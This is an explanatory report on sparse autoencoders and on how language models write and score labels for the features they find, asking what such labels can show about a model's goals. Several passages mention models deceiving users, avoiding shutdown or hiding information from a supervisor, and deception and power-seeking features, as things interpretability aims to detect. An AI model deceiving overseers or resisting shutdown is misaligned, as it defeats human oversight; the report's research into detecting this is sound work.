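# Automated labels for features inside language models, and what they can show about a model's goals

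## What is a feature, and how is one found without labels?

A feature is a recurring pattern in a neural network's internal activity, such as one that appears whenever the network processes French text. Researchers look for features in large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people cannot make sense of the raw numbers inside these models. A readable list of features could help people detect problems that they might miss by checking only a model's answers, such as the model deceiving its users or working towards a goal that nobody gave it.

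Current methods find thousands or millions of unnamed features. Usually a second language model writes a short description of each feature, called a label, after reading passages in which the feature is strongly active. Claims about a model's goals that rely on features therefore tend to rely on labels too, and the labels come from a different process than the features do.

### Activations, neurons and directions

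A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers use in their own computations. An activation with 512 numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

In some layers, each number in the activation is the output of a single neuron. The texts that make a neuron respond often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to interpret the activation one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it is active on several unrelated kinds of input.

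According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores concepts as directions in the space of activations, and these directions need not line up with single neurons. An activation is then roughly a sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A direction can involve hundreds of neurons, and one neuron can take part in hundreds of directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the model represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up a little of the others. This crowding is called superposition.

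Concepts can be crowded together because most of them are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two concepts, each present independently with probability p, share a single number. One concept adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as one concept and negative values as the other fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 1 percent, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each concept. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the concepts are.

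Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could store two concepts along perpendicular directions that happen to lie at 45 degrees to its neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. Bricken and colleagues argue that training can also favor polysemantic neurons. For a single on-off neuron that has to help predict four mutually exclusive continuations, they calculate a lower loss when it fires for two of them (about 0.7) than when it fires for one (about 0.8). A polysemantic neuron by itself is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and better evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit to interpret.

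### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that searches for directions instead. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a language model in 2023, at about the same time as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, stores the activations from one layer, and trains the SAE to rebuild each activation x from a small number of components. The calculation has two steps:

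f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a learned offset, b_enc. The function ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The result, f, is a list with one number per feature, and a feature fires on a token when its number is above zero. The lower line is the decoder. Each feature has its own direction, which is one column of the matrix W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's number, plus another learned offset.

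Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The rest is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by a number λ that the researcher sets, and it pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few features. The SAE could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every f and lengthening the matching directions. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding all directions at a fixed length, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its direction.

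In a small example, the activation is x = (1, 2, 0.2) and the SAE has two features. Feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). The encoder uses the same two vectors, and the offsets are zero.

The encoder computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for A and 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 for B. ReLU turns the negative value into 0, so only A fires, and the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 0). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² + 0.2² = 0.2. With λ at 0.1, the activity penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, so the loss is 0.42. Both directions have 0 as their third number, so the reconstruction loses whatever the model stored there.

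For the activation (2, 1, 0), the encoder gives A = 2 and B = 1, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. The 2 in the first position is the sum of 1.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so that neuron responds to both A and B.

Working SAEs differ from this one mainly in that they have far more features than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. An SAE can recover so many feature values from so few numbers only because nearly all of the values are zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the features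 missed up to 35 percent. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Discovery without a list of concepts

An older method, the supervised probe, starts with a concept the researcher has chosen, such as "this text is in French". The researcher gathers activations from texts with and without the concept, labels each activation yes or no, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about French. They may also carry information about many other things, which the probe doesn't reveal. The researcher has to name each further concept and collect labeled data for it.

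A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor a concept chosen in advance, because it is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. It therefore appeals to researchers who do not know what to look for, but it is less useful when they already have a concept in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose comparison Shi and colleagues review, tested classifiers built on SAE features against ordinary probes when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the training data. The ordinary probes did better on average in every condition.

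Training gives each feature an encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Running the SAE over a body of text then produces a long list of activations for each feature, one number per token. None of this describes the feature in words, so a person or a language model has to infer what it is about from the text on which it fires. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step with two examples. Someone who sees a feature fire on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" concludes that it is about mathematics, and someone who sees one fire on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" concludes that it is about misspellings. Kim and colleagues also note that no correct answer exists to check such a conclusion against, and that different explainers (the language models that write labels) have different biases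 and often contradict one another about the same feature.

Training a probe requires choosing a concept first. The thesis to examine is that an SAE finds features without a named hypothesis, and that human concepts and guesses come in later, when somebody labels those features.

### Choices that come before any label

Finding features without labels still involves assumptions, including the choice of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, states that if two features always occur together in the activation data, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. For example, if a corpus mentions a company only in connection with its lawsuits, an SAE trained on that corpus can't be relied on to learn separate features for the company and the lawsuits.

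The training corpus also affects the dictionary, the full set of features an SAE learns. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of general text through an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Some 15 percent of the features never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1 percent. On the general text, a smaller SAE with 16,000 features had a lower proportion of rarely active features, and the researchers took this to suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

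The number of features also matters because splitting one concept into many can lower the loss. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from exactly two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. A researcher could easily mistake those 1,000 features for fine structure in the data.

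The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". An SAE that matches the model uses two features on that word, and the penalty applies to both. If the direction of the "short" feature absorbs the S direction, the SAE can use one feature and reconstruct the activation just as well with a lower penalty. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues (2025) found such a case in the small model Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not fire on "short" and a feature tied to that word fired instead.

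The SAE's decoder also treats each concept as one direction with an amount attached, and some concepts may not fit that form. Engels and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey by Shi and colleagues, found days and months laid out in circles, which an SAE can cover only with several separate directions.

Even with all of this held constant, the result varies with chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were common to different runs. Agreement can be much higher. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found a close match for 94 percent of features between two runs with 3,072 features each. The difference in dictionary size may explain part of the gap. Paulo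 and Belrose also saw more stability in SAEs with the sparsity penalty described above than in a newer design that keeps only the strongest features on each token. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but should not be taken for a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on that question, although finding similar features in different models inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond any one model.

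These choices affect which candidate features an explainer can label, and a concept that the SAE has split, merged or missed will not get its own label. But none of them builds a named concept into the SAE, so it still differs from a probe in that respect.

### From firing to having an aim

Labels carry the most weight when they support a goal claim, a statement that a model has, pursues or hides an aim. "This model is trying to avoid being shut down" is a goal claim. "This model represents the topic of shutdown" is a claim about a topic. The two are easy to run together, because a label such as "deception" can suggest either. Suppose that a feature has that label. Four statements about it differ a good deal in strength:

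1. The feature fires on this token.
2. The model represents the concept of deception.
3. The model uses that representation to produce its output.
4. The model has an aim that involves deceiving someone.

A measurement of when a feature fires is true even if the feature's label is wrong. The claim that the model represents deception also requires the feature's activity to follow deception across many kinds of text, rather than something that often accompanies it, such as courtroom vocabulary. The strongest examples alone may be misleading, since most of a feature's activity is weaker.

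To show that a model uses a feature, someone has to change the feature inside the running model and watch the output. Shi and colleagues distinguish using a feature from representing it, because even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input easy to read off, including properties that nothing in the network uses. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as in "let's". Other effects are small. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in work that the survey covers, switched off single neurons that detect French text. The loss rose by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

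How well an SAE's labels predict when its features fire is also a weak guide to how well those features can steer a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them on both measures. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how any particular feature would behave.

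A model's use of a feature also doesn't establish what the model is aiming for. A model that writes a novel about a con man needs some representation of deception and uses it throughout. If a researcher turns the feature up and the model's answers become deceitful, the experiment shows that the feature can influence deceitful text, but not that the model was trying to deceive anyone before the researcher intervened. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from statistical presence in the activations up to an account that predicts behavior beyond the data behind it, and none of the levels concerns aims. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. They cautioned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world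 are different.

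## How does a language model write a label for a feature?

Until May 2023, researchers worked out what a neuron responded to by reading the texts that activated it most strongly and looking for what they had in common. This takes too long when a network has hundreds of thousands of neurons. That month, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to read the texts and write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

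In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 read these texts along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. The team used the strongest texts because GPT-4 wrote better explanations from them than from random ones. In a separate run, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on test texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

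Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that human explanations were still better than GPT-4's, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Part of the problem was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. OpenAI added that a neuron might also represent a single concept that people have no word for.

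SAE features seemed better suited to labeling, since each is supposed to be about one thing. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both adapted the method to them. But SAEs have so many features that labeling them was expensive. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, and $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model, Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, later published a full account of such a pipeline. Some of its steps reintroduce human assumptions.

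### Collecting places where the feature fires

Paulo and colleagues first took 10 million tokens of general text from RedPajama-v2, a public collection for training language models. They cut the text into passages of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature fired. In doing so, they assumed that whatever a feature responds to appears in this text often enough, and in enough variety, to be recognizable.

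Many features fire too rarely in this corpus to get a sound label. In the SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of the features in an average layer, or roughly 39,000, fired no more than 200 times, which is at most one token in 50,000. Half of these never fired, so the explainer has nothing to read. For the rest, it may have only a handful of snippets, perhaps from the same few documents, with little left over to test the label on. Paulo and colleagues left features with fewer than 200 firings out of their steering experiments.

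How often a feature fires depends on the text, so a feature that never fires in one sample may still be useful. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 percent of features never fired, which suggests that some need a lot of preceding text. With a corpus closer to the training data, the share firing fewer than 200 times fell from 30 to 15 percent, even with short passages. A feature tied to a rare behavior, such as hiding information from a supervisor, could easily never fire on general web text.

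A feature can also fire often but appear to mean different things in different corpora. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this for neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In text from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia passages, they were statements about events on particular dates. In novels, they were descriptions of characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. The neurons the researchers examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora.

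The top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space shared a pattern about as often as those for neurons did. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of ten top sentences for random directions, 80 percent of the sets for neurons, and 14 percent of sets of ten sentences drawn at random. So a clear pattern among a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. The study covered only 25 neurons and no SAE features, which may be less prone to this problem.

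Paulo and colleagues found that changing the corpus made little difference to how well labels scored. When a scorer used only the label to sort snippets by whether the feature fires on them, the median accuracy was 0.74 with one corpus and 0.76 with the other, and guessing would give 0.5. But similar scores don't rule out Bolukbasi's problem, since each of the three readings of neuron 221 fits the corpus it came from.

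### Choosing forty snippets

For each feature, the pipeline selects 40 snippets in which the feature fires at least once. Each snippet is 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand fires 10,000 times in the corpus, so the snippets given to the explainer include very few of those firings. More snippets don't seem to help much. Median accuracy on the sorting task rose from 0.71 with 10 snippets to 0.74 with 40, and was 0.73 with 60.

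Choosing a snippet length means guessing how far back the cause of a firing can lie. Thirty-two tokens are plenty for a feature that responds to a word or a phrase, but too few to show the cause when a feature responds to a contradiction between two distant paragraphs, or to a narrator who has been unreliable for several pages. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such long-range features and leave them for future work, because longer snippets would require either fewer examples or a stronger and more expensive explainer. With 32-token snippets, labeling a million features costs about $200.

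Researchers must also decide which firings to show. Bills and colleagues used only the strongest, which tend to give a narrower label than a sample from the whole range. In 2026, examples from several activation levels are common:

- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range.
- Kim and colleagues give one of their explainers five from each quarter and no extra share of the strongest.
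- Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use ten documents per feature, drawn from several activation levels and from documents where the feature is inactive.

Inactive documents give the explainer something that Paulo and colleagues' 40 snippets lack, which is evidence of where the feature stays silent.

The label can also depend on how the snippets are cut and highlighted. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each snippet ends at the token in question, so the explainer is not given the text after it. Dugan and colleagues center the snippet on the token with the strongest activation and highlight only tokens above 10 percent of the feature's maximum activation. The explainer therefore cannot distinguish weaker activations from tokens on which the feature did not fire.

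### One pattern, in a few words

In each text snippet, Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, and they list those tokens' activations after the snippet. They instruct the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe briefly what the examples have in common, to leave out uninformative examples, and not to list several possible interpretations.

One feature fired in snippets that included "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer wrote the label "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that such words often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

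The snippets share the idea of going back. The label includes that idea, but it starts with grammar and then widens to any directional movement or change. The grammatical part is doubtful because "return" is a noun in "a return of responsibility", so the label fits only if the feature fires on "of". The wider part would also cover "she stepped aside", which has nothing to do with going back. The shorter label "going back" would cover all four snippets. The choice between the two labels depends on whether the feature fires on "she stepped aside", but the explainer received only snippets in which the feature fired.

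The instructions are also written as if each feature had one pattern to find. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, an explainer that isn't allowed to list alternatives has to drop one or use a phrase vague enough to cover both. Because it can leave out uninformative examples, it can also ignore snippets that don't fit its label, which may be the best evidence against that label. *SAGE* (2025) describes the failure to account for features that respond to unrelated things as a weakness of labels written in a single pass. It has a language model propose several candidate labels and test them on the feature.

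The prompt gives the explainer a worked example of a good label, but the label includes a claim that the example's evidence can't settle. The example has three snippets, with the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". All three snippets are fairly cheerful, so the part about sentiment fits them. But a feature that responded to idioms of any mood could also have fired on all three, and the example has no gloomy idiom that would help distinguish the two possibilities.

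Other teams set tighter length limits. Dugan and colleagues allow 20 words. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares a ten-word limit to a default of one or two sentences, with an instruction to describe the "concept or pattern" the feature detects. That wording presupposes that the feature detects one. Short labels are easier to read and search, but they leave little room for an exception or a second meaning.

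### The explainer's own stock of concepts

An explainer can only label a feature with a concept it has, and it probably tries the concepts it encounters often first. Kim and colleagues sort the resulting errors into two kinds. In the first, the explainer misses a surface pattern, such as a shared group of letters. They show two features that both fire on tokens beginning with "sta". An explainer looking for a shared meaning in "status", "stain" and "staff" could easily miss the spelling. In the second, the explainer misses the context, such as the topic or tone of the passages.

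A larger explainer model writes better labels, up to a point. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, labels from Llama 3.1 8B had a median accuracy of 0.70 on the sorting task, compared with 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.74. The explainers may have caught up with people, but they also learned from human writing, so they may share people's concepts and overlook the same patterns. This kind of score can't distinguish between these explanations.

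Kim and colleagues also have no correct label to check against, so they use agreement between explainers instead, as researchers do when several people code the same interview. They have three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) label each feature independently, then they split the labels into phrases and measure how far the phrases agree. They note that agreement may reflect biases the explainers share, so they also test each label against the text.

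### Public directories of labels

Most people who use labels look up existing ones, usually on Neuronpedia, an open platform that Johnny Lin created in 2023. As of October 2026, users can search 50 million features and other directions from models including GPT-2, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes, and how often it fires. One way to search is to look for labels with text similar to a query. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the platform's code and four terabytes of data were open.

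The labels on Neuronpedia change when its methods do. Its main method used to follow Bills and colleagues. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a replacement that also shows the explainer the output tokens that the feature promotes most and the tokens that come right after the strongest firings. The explainer has to be as brief as possible, and it may answer in the form "say" plus a word or pattern, for a feature that mainly predicts what comes next. For three features, Lin compares the results:

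| Old method | New method |
|---|---|
| A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| A 23-word description | "sounds" |

In the second case, the explainer could not have found the pattern in the firing tokens alone, because the pattern was in the token that came next. In the strongest examples, that token was always the number 8. So the new labels come partly from better evidence and partly from offering the explainer a new form of answer. Lin expected the method to do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, but he had not yet found an example.

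According to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, the platform rewrote many of its labels for Gemma 2 in November 2025, although the features had not changed. It used another explainer prompt, designed for models that reason at length before they answer. A study that quotes a Neuronpedia label therefore needs to give the labeling method and date as well as the feature's number.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a label can describe a feature correctly without identifying it, because the same words may fit many other features. Someone who searches for "deception" and finds one feature with that label therefore can't assume that it is the only one.

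### Training a model to write labels

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use public labels to train a language model only to label features. Rather than show this explainer snippets, they insert the feature's direction (its decoder vector) into the explainer's activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, scaled to the size of the activation already there. This requires both models' activations to have the same number of dimensions, so they start from a version of the model whose features they want to label.

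Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote from snippets. In the second, it writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another language model writes texts to match each candidate. He and colleagues run these texts through the original model and record the feature's highest activation on each candidate's texts. The candidate with the highest value becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible but weaker one becomes the rejected answer. Further training then makes the explainer more likely to write labels like the preferred one. They do this twice.

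For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the label after the first stage was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written to match it activated the feature. The final label was narrower, covering the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including their cancellation and fate. All of the texts written to match this label activated the feature.

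For another feature, GPT-5's label was third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written to match this label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label was film titles that include the word "Hates", and a list of invented titles activated the feature strongly.

He and colleagues measured how often texts written from a label activate its feature. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 39 percent for labels by GPT-5, 40 percent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46 percent for labels by the trained explainer. The explainer's training signal may favor narrow labels because it depends on the single strongest activation. A label that describes only a feature's most powerful trigger can therefore score higher than one that also covers its weaker and more common uses.

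Even without the snippets, the labels still depend on human concepts, because the explainer first learns what a label looks like from GPT-4o mini. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trains another explainer of this kind, calls Neuronpedia's labels "gold", the usual machine learning term for reference answers, although those labels are an earlier explainer's guesses.

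## How is a label scored against the feature's activity?

An explainer will write a label for almost any set of snippets, even ones with nothing in common, so the labels have to be checked. Because there are millions of features, researchers leave the checking to another language model, the scorer. The scorer uses the label to make predictions about a set of test texts, and the researchers compare those predictions with the feature's recorded activations.

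The test texts should be new, since a label may fit only the snippets the explainer read. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released with their pipeline, draws the explainer's snippets and the test snippets with the same random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

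### Simulation

Simulation is the name for the correlation score that Bills and colleagues used. The scorer predicts a number for every token in the test texts, and the correlation is Pearson's:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the true and simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

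Suppose the true activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2.33 and 1.67. On the third token, the product of the two deviations is 5.67 × 8.33 = 47.2. On the fifth, which the simulation missed, it is 3.67 × (−1.67) = −6.1. The four tokens where both activations are 0 add 3.9 each, so the numerator is 56.7. The squared deviations sum to 67.3 for the true values and 83.3 for the simulated ones, and the square root of their product is 74.9. The score is 56.7 / 74.9, or about 0.76.

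The label missed one of the two firings and still scored 0.76. With another hundred tokens where the feature was inactive, all predicted correctly, it would score 0.80, the threshold Bills and colleagues used for a well-explained neuron. If the scorer had predicted 10 for both firings, when the true values were 8 and 6, the score would have been 0.985. Predicting where the feature fires therefore matters much more than predicting how strongly it fires. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the score.

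The score also depends on the scorer. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A low score can therefore be due to a weak scorer. A label can also score well because the scorer and the explainer share a mistake. If both use "irony" for any negative remark, the label "irony" will pass and mislead a human reader. For this reason, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a study of image models, recommend using different models to write and score the labels. Bills and colleagues checked for a related problem, labels that work as a private code between models, and according to Atkinson and Feucht found that people also preferred the labels with higher scores.

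### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also fits many uses of the word where the feature doesn't fire, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because the feature also fires after "won't".

Two proportions measure these errors. A label's precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label. Its recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the feature fire. The broad label for "stop" has perfect precision and low recall, and the narrow one has low precision and perfect recall. Many papers, including EleutherAI's, swap the two names because they treat the label as a predictor of when the feature fires.

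A good score has to penalize both errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with an example in which a neuron that fires on pets is tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

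| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that is active on pets, precision alone cannot separate the label "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot separate it from "dog" or "cat". Only the overlap between the label and the feature's activity identifies "pet" as the right label.

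Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks on scoring methods. In the first, they randomly delete half of the marks showing where the concept is present, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the second, they add false marks, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound method should give the altered version a lower score. Five of the 18 methods they tested passed both checks, including the overlap measure and Pearson correlation. Simulation, as researchers usually run it, did not pass, because of the texts they use.

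### Top-and-random test texts

A feature is inactive on nearly all text. If researchers test a label on ten random passages, the feature may not fire in any of them, and the correlation is then undefined because the true activations do not vary. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on five passages that activate the neuron most strongly combined with five random ones. This "top-and-random" mixture became common because it gives a steadier score from few texts.

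Scoring a label on the top passages and five random ones also misses labels that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in the test passages. The top passages were chosen because they activate the neuron, which means they contain "2000". If one random passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

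With this mixture, a scorer can also get credit for picking out the right passages without finding the right tokens. Suppose the true activations are 0, 8, 0 in a top passage and 0, 0, 0 in a random one. A scorer that predicts 1 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second gets a correlation of 0.45, although it doesn't identify which token the feature fired on.

Chen measured how much this could matter for 400 neurons in OpenAI's published data. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average, while a predictor that used each passage's true average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.288. The files also list the five top passages first, so Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and the text and predicts activity throughout the first five. It scored 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it didn't have access to the order, and Chen thought of the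 rule only after looking at the data. But the result makes it hard to treat a score of 0.2 on such texts as evidence that a label is any good.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. SAE features are inactive so often that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of the variation in their activity. Paulo and colleagues proposed scores based on this idea that take less compute.

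Detection is the sorting task on which their labels had a median accuracy of 0.74. The scorer reads the label and five snippets in random order, then answers 1 for each snippet it judges to fit the label and 0 for each of the others. In their main experiments, each feature has 100 snippets on which it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it does not fire.

In fuzzing, the snippets also have marks around certain tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's original version, the feature fires in every snippet. Five out of seven snippets have marks on the tokens where it fires, and the other two have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it doesn't.

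Fuzzing and detection miss different mistakes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labeled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection, which is worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the words were marked, so the scorer could easily accept "is" as a linking verb. In detection, without the marks, it rejected both sentences and accepted others that contain linking verbs but do not activate the feature. The label describes the kind of token but omits the context that matters, and fuzzing does not reveal the omission.

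Detection has the opposite weakness. The scorer never has to identify where in the snippet the feature fires, so a label with the right topic but the wrong word can pass. Simulation tests location more strictly than detection or fuzzing. One label, for web addresses with query parameters (the part after a question mark), scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could distinguish web addresses from other text but could not identify which part of the address made the feature fire.

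Detection and fuzzing are poor at catching labels that are too broad when the snippets where the feature is inactive are chosen at random. Few random snippets contain the word "stop", so a scorer given the label "the word stop" seldom has a chance to accept one wrongly. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking these snippets from features with similar directions, which would provide more near misses. EleutherAI had tried this in 2024, but its method didn't properly account for similar features that fire together.

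Fuzzing has a further difficulty with its wrongly marked snippets. EleutherAI reported that its scorers failed badly at recognizing them, even though the marks were on random tokens. In other versions the marks can give the answer away. Chen looked at fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. The platform had cut most of the snippets so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token has a mark, without reading the label, was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the language models that had done the scoring. (Both figures average the accuracy on firing and silent snippets.)

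Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on silent snippets were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy would fall to 88 percent. The language models also showed little sign of using the shortcut, since they mostly answered correctly in the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer. A fuzzing score of 0.84 may still reflect a good label, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

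### Surprisal and embedding scores

Two other scores from Paulo and colleagues don't require yes-or-no answers. For one of them, the surprisal score, a language model estimates how probable a snippet is after reading the label, and again after reading the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". If the label is "text related to banking", it should make a snippet about a bank's branches more probable, but not a snippet about football. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen snippet on which the feature fires gains more probability from the label than a randomly chosen snippet on which it is silent, so guessing gives 0.5.

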